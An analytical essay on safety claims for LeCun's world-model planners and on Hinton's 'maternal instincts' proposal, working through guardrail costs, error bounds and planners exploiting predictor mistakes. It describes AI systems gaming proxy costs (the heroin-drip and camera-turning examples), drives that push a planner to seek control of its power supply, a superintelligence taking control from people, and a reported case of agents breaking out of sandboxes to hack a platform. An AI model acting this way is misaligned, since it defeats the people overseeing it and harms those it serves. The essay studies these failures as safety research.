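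People often cite an older theorem in support of the same conclusion, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. According to Richens and colleagues, the paper proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model, but the response could be identical for every situation. For example, a bolt can hold a door shut in all weathers, but few people would say that the bolt models the wind.

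### When the evidence and the claim use different senses

These senses can combine into an argument that looks valid:

1. To check a plan for safety, an overseer needs a world model that predicts what the plan will do.
2. This system has a world model.
3. An overseer can therefore use the system to check plans for safety.

Like the argument about a robot's System 2, this one equivocates if its premises use the term in different senses. Suppose the evidence for step 2 is that a network generates realistic video of traffic. Take 1,000 invented clips in which a child steps into the road. In 990 the driver brakes and nobody is hurt. In the other 10 the driver does not brake, and the car hits the child in 8. A network that predicts how such scenes usually continue would correctly put the chance of a collision at

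$$\frac{8}{1000} = 0.8 \text{ percent}.$$

A planner that is considering whether to brake needs to know the chance of a collision if it does not, which in these clips is

$$\frac{8}{10} = 80 \text{ percent}.$$

Even this figure could be misleading if the drivers who failed to brake were also driving faster than the rest. LeCun's definition requires a causal model, one that predicts the outcome of an intervention. Neither realistic video nor accurate prediction of ordinary traffic shows that a network has such a model.

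The theorem about general agents can lead to a subtler version of the mistake. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer, in line with proposals to verify plans against a predictive model. But the theorem is weakest for rare events. If an accident follows an action once in 1,000 times, the error bound with the same $n$ and $\delta$ as before is about 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An extracted model that assigned the accident zero probability would still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may never learn such unlikely outcomes.

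The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which matters even more for safety because it rules out permanent harm. If a robot kills someone, no sequence of actions leads back to the earlier situation, so the theorem does not cover environments where this can happen.

Even a world model of the right type can cover too little. Robert Worden argues in *AI and World Models* that the usual definitions concentrate on physical laws and objects, whereas AI systems can do as much harm in the social world. For example, an assistant robot might read a patient's test results aloud in a crowded waiting room. A physical model would correctly predict no physical damage or injury, but it would miss the harm to the patient's privacy. Worden therefore asks for a model that includes people's beliefs and relationships. He also wants engineers to build it from symbolic or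 conventional software so that they can prove things about it, but nobody has yet shown how to represent human social life in that form.

The distinctions matter to regulators too. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Russell Wald, the institute's executive director, warns that errors in a model that guides a robot or a vehicle can injure people. Li says in the same interview that renderers, simulators and planners need very different governance. If a rule required "a tested world model" without saying which kind, a company could submit evidence that its model produces realistic images, even when the machine using it has to predict the results of its own movements.

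## What safety constraints on a model-based planner guarantee

The controller that LeCun calls "System 2" has a world model that predicts the results of the machine's own actions, which a safety check needs. The controller can discard a bad plan before acting on it, an advantage over a machine that detects a danger only after causing it. LeCun says such systems can be safe by design. To judge that claim, a reviewer needs to know how the search applies the guardrails and what happens when the predictor is wrong.

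### One planning cycle

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the fullest account of the design. It is a position paper that combines ideas LeCun credits mostly to earlier work. The design has the same parts as the controller he drew at Brown, and the paper uses the name "actor" for the part that searches. In a robot told to carry a cup to the sink, the actor would try out a series of movements in the world model, then change them repeatedly to lower the total predicted cost. After finding a low-cost series, the robot would make only the first movement or the first few, then look again and repeat the search.

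Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In the classical version, they write the model and the costs themselves, whereas LeCun's machine would learn the model and part of the cost. To improve a series of movements, the actor can use gradients, which show how a small change to each movement would change the total cost, or it can try many series and keep the best.

The cost module, which scores the predicted states, has a fixed part and a trained part that estimates the fixed part's future values. LeCun puts the guardrails in the fixed part and says neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change it, so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. The configurator, which is the executive-control module, sets the weight of each cost. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal because he does not specify how it would divide a task into subgoals.

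Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said in his April 2026 lecture that acting without predicting the consequences might be dangerous. That is a good reason to want a predictor, but a machine with one is not necessarily safe, because it could predict harm and still act.

### How the safety claim has changed

LeCun's strongest wording came first. In slides for a talk at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) described guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and stated that "Costs minimization gives guarantees". In slides for a Harvard lecture, also titled *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", which is extra training that adjusts how a finished model behaves. He used nearly the same words in Paris in February 2025,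 as transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and added that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them.

AMI Labs, the company LeCun now chairs, says on its website that it is building systems that "are controllable and safe". It says world models let these systems plan "subject to safety guardrails", and it lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. The claim in the 2026 lecture slides is only that guardrails "implement safety constraints". This is weaker than "ensure safety", because a component can implement a constraint badly.

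Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that, at a conference in July 2025, LeCun compared the safety of future AI systems to that of jetliners. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, replied that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. In the same session, LeCun acknowledged a large gap in the plan, which is that nobody has yet worked out how to design guardrails that keep AI systems from doing dangerous things. "Safe by design" is therefore best read as describing where he wants safety to come from.

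### A penalty has a price

In the 2022 paper, the total cost is a weighted sum and a guardrail is one of the terms, so a large enough reduction in task cost can outweigh a violation. Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler. The long way round takes 30 seconds, which the planner counts as a task cost of 30, and has a guardrail cost of 0. Reaching over the child's head has a task cost of 12 and a guardrail cost of 10. The totals are 30 and 22, so the planner chooses to reach over the child.

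Doubling the guardrail's weight raises the second total to 32, and the robot goes round. But if a chair blocks the way and raises the detour's total to 40, the robot reaches over the child again. The designer can raise the weight further, but has to know the largest advantage an unsafe action could have in any task.

A hard constraint removes the trade. With the same symbols as before, the planner solves

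$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat{s}_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for } t = 1,\dots,T, \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

where $g$ is a guardrail function that is positive for any state it classifies as unsafe. However much time it would save, a plan with a positive $g$ anywhere along the way is out. The phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests this version. But LeCun's 2026 diagrams still draw the guardrails as costs, so they leave open which version AMI Labs will build.

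A hard constraint may rule out every plan, for example when the toddler is already too close. The designer then needs a fallback, such as the backup controller in a Simplex system, and has to show that the fallback is safe too.

If the search returns only plans that satisfy the constraint, then $g(\hat{s}_t) \le 0$ for every predicted state of the chosen plan. This is guaranteed however bad the predictor is. If a broken predictor always returned the description of an empty kitchen, every plan would pass the check, including the one with the oil.

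### From predicted states to real ones

To turn this into a statement about the real kitchen, the designer has to add assumptions:

- **Prediction error:** for every plan the search can reach, the real state $s_t$ differs from the predicted state $\hat{s}_t$ by at most a known amount $\varepsilon_t$.
- **Coverage:** $g$ is positive for every state that is actually harmful.
- **Steepness:** a small difference between two states changes $g$ by at most $L$ times that difference.
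- **Search:** the planner accepts a plan only if it passes with a margin, $g(\hat{s}_t) \le -L\varepsilon_t$.

It then follows that

$$g(s_t) \le g(\hat{s}_t) + L\,\lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t\rVert \le -L\varepsilon_t + L\varepsilon_t = 0,$$

so no real state during the plan is harmful. Control engineers call this tightening the constraint, and it is a standard method in robust model-predictive control, the branch of the field that plans for bounded errors.

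For example, suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person. The guardrail is $g = 10 - d$, where $d$ is the distance in centimetres, and $L$ is 1. If the predicted distance is never wrong by more than 3 centimetres, the planner should accept only plans that keep the hand at least 13 centimetres away in the model's predictions. The 3 centimetres must include any error caused by the person moving in ways the model did not predict.

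Errors also grow along a plan, because each prediction starts from the last. If one step adds an error of at most $e$, and the predictor enlarges an existing error by a factor of at most $K$, then

$$\varepsilon_t \le e\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{t-1}) = e\,\frac{K^t - 1}{K - 1}.$$

With $e$ at half a centimetre and $K$ at 1.2, the error is at most 1.8 centimetres after three steps but could reach 13 after ten. The planner would then have to keep the hand 23 centimetres away at the tenth step, which may make the task impossible.

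Replanning discards accumulated error because each cycle starts from a new image, but it does not help if the robot has already reached a position from which every continuation is unsafe. So the designer also has to prove that a safe plan will still exist at the next cycle. This is the same as requiring a Simplex system to stay in recoverable states.

LeCun's planner makes the error bound harder to obtain, because it predicts abstract descriptions instead of distances. A description is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell how many centimetres an error of 0.1 represents. Two kitchens that differ only in the position of a child's hand may have almost the same description. Then $g$ has to change very steeply to separate them, so $L$ is huge and the required margin may exclude every plan. If the perception module omits the hand from the description, no guardrail that works on the description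 can protect it.

### One hundred unsafe plans

Measuring a guardrail's average error is much easier than proving a bound for every plan. A team might test the guardrail on 10,000 typical plans and find that it classifies 99 percent of them correctly. But the planner carries out whichever passing plan has the lowest predicted cost, which is not a typical plan.

Suppose the search considers 100 unsafe plans, and the guardrail misses each one with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

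$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

or 63 percent. An unsafe plan that passes is not necessarily the one the robot carries out. But unsafe plans are often shortcuts, like reaching over the toddler, and if the plan that passes is also the cheapest, the planner will choose it. A longer search makes this worse unless the guardrail is far more accurate:

| Unsafe plans considered | At least one passes, 1% missed | At least one passes, 0.01% missed |
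|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |

The chance that any dangerous plan passes depends heavily on whether the guardrail's mistakes are independent. If the guardrail errs on all 100 plans or on none, perhaps because a table hides the child, that chance is only 1 percent, but it rises to 100 percent if the mistakes never coincide. A tester who doesn't know how the mistakes are related can say only that the chance lies between those two limits. When the mistakes do coincide, the robot will probably repeat the dangerous action every time it meets the same scene.

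LeCun used the same arithmetic against language models in 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of making an answer wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37 percent of the time. He concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. The long proofs that language models now produce suggest that these assumptions were too pessimistic. A critic could object to the 63 percent for similar reasons, but someone who accepts the formula as an argument against language models should also worry about guardrails.

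The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the planner encounters the predictor's mistakes only by chance. A gradient search repeatedly adjusts a plan in whatever direction improves its predicted score. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the hand will miss the child on some short, unusual path, the search will tend to move towards that path.

### What happens when a planner searches a learned model

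LeCun is a co-author of the clearest experiment on this. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared what a planner expected with what a simulator said would happen. They defined the model-simulator gap as

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ the distance after the simulator has run the same actions. A large positive gap means that the plan looks much better in the model than it is.

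They measured the gap on 50 new examples of a maze task. The gap grew as the gradient search continued, because the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not. They also tested the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near those. It produced almost no gap with the same kind of world model. So a predictor's accuracy alone does not determine how safe the plans are, because two planners can use the same predictor and differ greatly in how often they reach the places where it is wrong.

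Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The world model trains on the recorded actions of experts, and a gradient search soon moves outside what those recordings cover. Training also teaches the model to predict the next state, which doesn't make its gradients useful, so the search can settle on a plan that is good only in the model's predictions.

The experiment measured distance from a goal and had no guardrail. But a gradient search does not treat safety separately, so an error that hides a collision lowers the total cost just as an error that hides a wall does. The result for the cross-entropy method is encouraging, but it comes from a maze, and that method also selects the candidates with the lowest predicted cost.

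OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should keep a program from affecting anything outside. He called such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the agents pursued a goal through a gap in a constraint. The system was not one of LeCun's planners, but a planner with a gap in its guardrail could do the same while working as designed.

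### Methods that reduce or penalise model error

LeCun's 2023 slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems to solve, along with preventing bad plans in parts of the space where the model is uncertain. Researchers have since made progress on the first, mainly by changing how they train the model or how the search uses it.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the planner make its mistakes in a simulator and training the model on the actual outcomes. Gradient-based planning did not improve, and they conclude that more data alone is not enough. The method also requires a simulator, which a household robot's designers may not have.

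Their other method, adversarial training, worked. For each training example it looks for the small changes to the state and the action that most increase the model's error, and then trains the model to do well despite them:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\ \lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\ a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2\right].$$

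Here $z_t$ describes the state, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ limit the size of the changes. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on a range of navigation and manipulation tasks, in a tenth of the time.

This is good evidence for a more reliable planner, but it does not bound the error. The method only approximates the worst change, using a single calculation, and only near the training examples. The formula also trains the model to predict the original outcome even after the action has changed slightly. That smooths the model's predictions, which matters for safety because some real outcomes depend on slight changes. A hand that moves one centimetre further may knock over a glass, and a model trained to ignore small differences could miss it.

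*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the search instead. Its planner adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, with a penalty wherever a state differs from what the model predicts from the previous state. An optimiser can exploit this by finding odd states for which the model predicts whatever the plan requires. The planner therefore blocks the gradients that pass through the model's state inputs, so that only changes to the actions can alter a prediction. This made plans drift towards whatever the current actions would produce, whether or not that was near the goal.

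Neither method tells the planner when to distrust a prediction. LeCun's 2022 paper contains a proposal that partly does. The world model would predict several possible futures for each plan, and the planner would minimise a combination of the average cost and its variance:

$$\text{mean}(C) + \beta \cdot \text{variance}(C),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. Suppose a slow plan always costs 5, while a fast one costs nothing 99 times in 100 and 100 otherwise. The fast plan's average cost is 1, so a planner that considers only the average would choose it. Its variance is 99. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the fast plan scores 10.9 and the slow one 5, and the planner chooses the slow plan.

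The protection works only if the accident appears among the futures the planner examines. If the planner samples ten futures, there is a 90 percent chance that none contains the accident, in which case the fast plan appears to have no cost and no variance. Examining every future soon becomes impossible, since two possible outcomes per step give more than a million futures after 20 steps. LeCun notes this growth and says the search will have to discard some branches, which might include the dangerous ones.

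Planning for the worst case, which LeCun's slides list as an option, is the more cautious choice. Meta AI gives the example of a driver who slows down before a junction in case another car ignores the stop sign. Worst-case planning works for dangers that the model includes. If the model predicts the wrong outcome with high confidence, its predicted futures are all similar, so both the variance and the worst case look fine. In De Neys's account, people who are confidently mistaken likewise have no reason to deliberate.

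### Actions that the guardrail never sees

Planning takes time, so LeCun proposes that the machine plan a task carefully, then train a fast network to produce the same actions directly. When this network chooses the actions, which is the architecture's "Mode 1", the machine uses neither the world model nor the cost. The guardrails are part of the cost, so in this mode nothing checks the actions against them before the machine moves.

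The fast network is an ordinary trained network, so even if it learned safe behavior from safe plans, it may fail in situations those plans did not cover. Any guarantee for the planner therefore stops applying when the robot switches to the fast mode, which it would probably use most for familiar tasks. LeCun mentions a safer arrangement, in which the fast network only provides a starting point for the planner's search.

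A similar gap appears in his design for a chatbot. The planner would search for an abstract representation of a good answer, subject to guardrail costs for factual accuracy and toxicity, and a language model would turn the result into words. The slide describing this design includes the sentence "Costs minimization gives guarantees". Any such guarantees apply to the abstract representation, but the user reads text from a language model, and the same slides include the claim that language models "are not controllable". The last step might still be reliable, since putting a finished thought into words is easier than having it, but someone would have to measure its reliability.

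### What separate components make possible

None of this makes the design worse than its rivals. In a single network that maps images to movements, nobody can point to the safety constraint, and changing it means retraining the network. A planner of LeCun's type keeps the goal, the guardrail and the predictor separate. Engineers could raise the minimum distance from a person from 10 to 20 centimetres by editing one number, and the planner would apply the new limit to its predictions from the next cycle. Agrawal and colleagues likewise describe planning tasks that users set after training, without retraining. However, a new rule can only concern something in the state description, so a limit on noise will not work if the description leaves out sound.

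Separate components also allow inspection. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay about the 2022 paper, argues that an overseer could read the machine's plan and check it for catastrophic states before allowing it to act. The plan would also be more trustworthy than a language model's chain of thought in one respect. Its predicted outcomes help determine which action the planner chooses, while a chain of thought may be only an account written alongside the model's choice.

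According to the essay, this depends on learning to interpret the predictor's internal numbers, and commenters disagree about how hard that would be. One thinks interpretation may be nearly impossible in this design but would be even harder in others. Another asks how a guardrail could reliably refer to humans in a world model whose contents are obscure and may change as it learns.

Inspection also depends on each part performing only its own function, which the dispute over the architecture's labels put in doubt. According to the essay, the risk that a part will take on another's function is greatest when engineers train all the parts together. Training the predictor separately on recorded data reduces this risk. Agrawal and colleagues train their predictor this way and keep the network that interprets the images fixed.

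A modular planner also lets engineers test the predictor with little extra work, because after every movement the robot can compare the state it predicted with the state it observes. This comparison tests the predictor continuously during ordinary operation, on the plans that the search actually chose, and engineers could stop the robot when the errors exceed the $\varepsilon_t$ that they assumed. This test is less useful for rare accidents, where the first large error may be the injury itself.

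### Testing the guardrail

The experiments closest to LeCun's proposal test how well the planner performs tasks, but they leave the safety component untested. V-JEPA 2, a system from his group at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories where it had collected no data, according to the abstract that Language Log reprints. The robot received a picture of the desired result and planned towards it. LeCun's diagram of a related robot planner, DINO-WM, shows a world model and a distance from the target, but no guardrail. Agrawal and colleagues' planner also minimises only the distance from its goal.

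A test of the guardrail would need to run the search at full strength, because a weak search may never find the errors that a strong one exploits. The testers would set up scenes in which the shortest path is unsafe, such as one with a dummy's arm between the robot and the sink. They would then carry out the plans that the guardrail approved and count how many brought the robot's hand too close to the dummy. To use invented figures, they might find 4 violations in 1,000 approved plans. If the count rose to 40 when the planner had ten times as long to search, that would show that extra computation was making the robot more dangerous.

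## Instinct, empathy and maternal care as names for cost functions

If a guardrail forbids a robot's hand from coming within 10 centimetres of a person, a tester can use a dummy and count the violations. LeCun also wants guardrails that nobody knows how to measure, such as empathy. His 2022 design places empathy in the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the planner's cost module, along with hunger, pain and curiosity. These drives usually work well enough to keep animals alive, so a reader may assume that the machine's versions will work too.

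### One number for discomfort

The intrinsic cost takes a description of a present or predicted situation and returns a single number, which LeCun's paper calls the agent's "discomfort". Excess force on a joint, dangerous heat or a low battery would raise it. Standing up might lower it, which would encourage a legged robot to walk. The paper briefly describes social drives that would make people's company and praise rewarding to the robot and their pain unpleasant, and would make it feel "good" when it perceived joy in people nearby.

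The critic is the trained part that predicts this number. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), by LeCun and Anna Dawid, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

In the 2022 paper the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum,

$$IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s),$$

where each $IC_i$ is one drive and $u_i$ its weight. Although LeCun wants the module protected from any change, the configurator can adjust the weights for each task. Suppose a patient's distress adds 8 to the cost at full weight. If the configurator cuts the weight to a tenth for an urgent task, the distress adds 0.8, and the robot may hurry on although nobody has altered the empathy formula. A designer who wanted to protect empathy would also have to set a minimum weight.

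LeCun compares the module's role to that of the amygdala in the brain. The comparison fits poorly because the module must never learn, while the amygdala is one of the best-studied sites of emotional learning. When a rat hears a tone before each of several electric shocks, connections in its amygdala change, and it starts to freeze at the tone alone. LeCun may have meant only that both signal what is good or bad for the agent, but then the comparison does not support keeping the module fixed.

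### Writing the empathy term

Steven Byrnes works full time on how to write such a module. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that LeCun's paper does not explain how to write one and that its suggestions would probably produce a dangerous machine.

Byrnes objects to hunger, pain and curiosity because they give a capable planner reasons to seek control. A robot that minimises hunger, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and removing all three drives would not be enough anyway, because many other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. Byrnes points out that treating the robot kindly would not be enough either, because a sociopath also feels hunger and pain, and may return kindness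 only while it is useful.

The social drives are supposed to counter this. Since the paper does not say how to program them, Byrnes suggests what LeCun may have in mind:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves about.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
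3. Combine the ratings into one score, counting pain as negative.
4. Train a network to predict the score from any frame, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they constantly thank it in their delirium. The scene scores 10 on the first four questions and 0 on pain. He uses it to illustrate how the score could go wrong, and says he isn't predicting this particular outcome.

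More accurate ratings would not solve the problem, because the ratings cover only the scenes that people saw and the planner will consider others. Let $W$ be the cost that the designers wanted a plan to have, $C$ the cost that the frozen network would give its results, and $\hat{V}$ the cost that the critic predicts. Then

$$\hat{V} - W = (\hat{V} - C) + (C - W).$$

The term $C - W$ is the classifier's error. In Byrnes's example, a robot that enjoys films of happy people starts making its own and discovers that certain distorted textures score higher than any real face. The term $\hat{V} - C$ is the critic's error. A machine able to invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything in its experience, and the critic may wrongly predict a very low cost for some of them. As with guardrails, the planner's search will tend toward both kinds of error.

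Byrnes mentions that engineers might not need a perfect classifier if they could read the critic's internal workings well enough to compare $\hat{V}$ with $W$ directly. He also sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but the obvious versions would stop the machine from learning or inventing anything.

### Replies under the post

In one of several technical replies to the post, a commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the internal state already computed by the perception module and world model, not raw video. The commenter added that this state might represent "this person is suffering" more directly than pixels do.

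Byrnes answered that this might reduce the classifier's error but would leave the critic's error in place. It could also make labelling harder, because the right label for someone who feels physically well but is mentally distressed depends on which aspect the internal state represents, and labellers cannot easily tell. The internal state also changes as the world model learns, whereas the intrinsic cost is fixed. A number that stands for pain in March might stand for something else by June, but the intrinsic cost would still score it as pain.

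Another participant proposed training extra networks to translate the internal states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people and the other modules could keep up. The participant estimated that the higher levels of the world model might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. That would address the mismatch, but it would reduce the adaptability that LeCun wants from a learned model.

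A third reply offered a better target, in which the machine would predict how people today would judge each outcome if they were well informed and free of manipulation. This handles the heroin example, since almost everyone would reject that future in advance. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to make LeCun's proposal less bad, but maintained that nobody has a version that gives strong reason to expect safety. The commenter conceded that a machine might understand such a target without pursuing it.

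The module scores the situation as the machine perceives it, so the machine can lower the cost by perceiving less. According to one comment, better labels cannot fix this problem. For example, if seeing people in pain raises a robot's cost, the robot could lower it either by helping an injured person or by turning its camera away.

Psychologists also distinguish concern for someone who is suffering from distress at seeing them suffer, though people call both empathy. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had participants watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. When participants could easily stop watching, most of those who believed she was unlike them left, while most of those who believed she was like them offered to take her place. Leaving would have relieved their own distress, so Batson attributed the offers to concern for her. The paper describes the robot's empathy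 as "finding their pain unpleasant", which covers only the distress.

### A mother or a servant

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the more ambitious proposal that tech companies give AI models "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports that he offered this as an answer to AI's tendency to seek more control. According to illuminem, Hinton said that a baby's control over its mother is the only working model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He rejected forcing AI to submit, and told CNN that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me".

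LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a "simplified version" of LeCun's own objective-driven AI, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He named two essential guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, and called such hardwired objectives the equivalent of instincts or drives. The Decoder also reports some of the simpler rules he listed, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

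The knife rule shows that comparing a rule to an instinct need not obscure what the rule requires. An engineer can define "near" in centimetres, limit the arm's speed and count violations. "Empathy" and "submission" don't give the engineer such a concrete starting point, and they can conflict. If a drunk man asks a robot for another whisky, submission would mean pouring it, but empathy may mean refusing. What the robot does depends on how its designer weighs the two.

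LeCun's reply also obscures a disagreement, because a good mother does not submit to her child. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against a person's immediate wishes for that person's wider good. This is reasonable when a toddler reaches for a stove, but an adult might not want a machine to decide which wishes count. Rousse also worries that if machines take over people's planning and difficult conversations, people will lose some of their capacity to care about things. A machine could do this harm even while keeping everyone healthy.

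Rousse adds that caring, in the sense of something mattering to someone, is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their business. Mothers, too, sometimes harm other people's children to benefit their own. A designer still has to specify what the machine should care about and which limits it must respect.

### What they have specified since

Neither man appears to have published an empathy function. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) comes closest on LeCun's side. It proposes machines that learn over a lifetime under the direction of a fixed controller, while a slower process modelled on evolution selects their starting design. People would still write the fitness function for that selection, and the paper does not give one for human welfare.

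The paper does describe how simple an inborn signal can be. A newborn's preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a light background, which is enough to point the infant towards people it can learn from. The signal would be a poor objective to maximise, because a planner could raise its score by printing T shapes. Dupoux and colleagues recognise this danger and call it "alignment hacking". Animals act on internal signals that can stop matching their environment, which sometimes leads to addiction or self-harm, and machines that rely on similar signals may have similar problems.

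Hinton has mostly repeated the aim. He once told the University of Toronto, without mentioning mothers, that he hoped AI would care much more about people than about itself, "unlike people". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". He called for maternal instincts again at a New York summit in 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), whose headline also mentions a dispute among cognitive scientists.

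Hinton's practical proposals have concerned regulation. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he wants independent evaluators to test models for the government, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In the interview Ma describes, Hinton also said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because that is how to get things done. If so, maternal care might keep people safe without leaving them in charge.

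### How parental care works in animals

Biologists have found something like a built-in circuit for parental care. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard studied cells in the medial preoptic area, a region at the base of the mouse brain. Mice that lost many of these cells became worse parents. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers switched the cells on, the males groomed them. This fits LeCun's idea that a drive can have its own component. It also shows that a male can have the circuit for care and still kill pups, because the circuit's effect depends on his state. Males normally become gentler after mating, around the time their own young would be born.

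Care can also be highly selective. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of giving birth, and she will butt away other lambs that try to feed. Farmers get around this by dressing an orphan in a dead lamb's skin so that the bereaved mother accepts it.

The ewe responds to a smell that normally identifies her lamb, and other animals exploit such cues. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest. In 1998 Nicholas Davies and colleagues reported that a single cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. When they played recordings of these calls beside a large chick of another species, the warblers brought it more food. The frozen classifier in Byrnes's example has the same weakness, since a scene can produce the cue without the welfare that usually accompanies it. A planner would also search for scenes that score well,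 whereas the warbler does not seek out chicks that trigger more feeding.

Parents also limit what they give. Burying beetles raise their larvae on a dead animal, and they eat some of the larvae when there are too many for the food available. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers explained why even a devoted mother and her young should disagree. Suppose another week of milk brings a lamb a benefit $B$ but costs its mother's future lambs $C$. The mother is equally related to all of them, so natural selection favours giving the milk when $B > C$. The lamb shares on average only half as many genes with a full sibling as with itself, so selection favours demanding the milk when

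$$B > \tfrac{1}{2}C.$$

When $B$ lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}C$ and $C$, the lamb benefits from demanding more milk and the mother benefits from refusing it. So even in Hinton's example of a human mother and baby, the baby has only partial control. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy documented in *Mother Nature* (1999) how strongly human mothers' commitment can depend on their circumstances and on help from others.

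The evolutionary reason for maternal care does not apply to a robot, which shares no genes with the people in its care. Its designers would have to build in the drive, and decide whom the robot looks after and when it may stop.

### What the existence of care supports

A serious argument still supports the analogy. Evolution had no labelled examples and no theory of welfare, but it produced animals that feed and defend creatures much weaker than themselves, sometimes making great sacrifices to do so. So a brain can care about someone it could easily overpower.

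Maternal care sometimes extends beyond an animal's own young. Jay Rosenblatt found in 1967 that virgin female rats, which usually avoid pups, began to look after unrelated ones after about a week of contact. People adopt children and nurse strangers. Human care also adapts to new knowledge, which matters more for AI. A mother who learns that honey can poison a baby stops giving it, although she has no instinct about honey. Simple inborn signals and a lifetime of learning somehow combine to produce a concern that applies even to situations that never arose during human evolution, which is what a designer of caring machines needs.

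Byrnes accepts this as a decent argument that the problem has a solution. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and says nobody knows what those lines are. He also warns that the result might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which engineers could hardly reproduce.

Even a successful copy of human parental care would have its failure rate, since some parents neglect or abuse their children. Those failures are spread over millions of different people, but if a company installed one cost function in a million robots, every robot would have the same faults.

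### Before and after someone writes the function

The argument from evolution supports the claim that some cost function $C$ would make a machine both safe and useful. A safety claim has to be about the particular function $C_0$ that the machine uses:

$$\exists\, C:\ \text{safe}(C)\ \text{and}\ \text{useful}(C) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \text{safe}(C_0).$$

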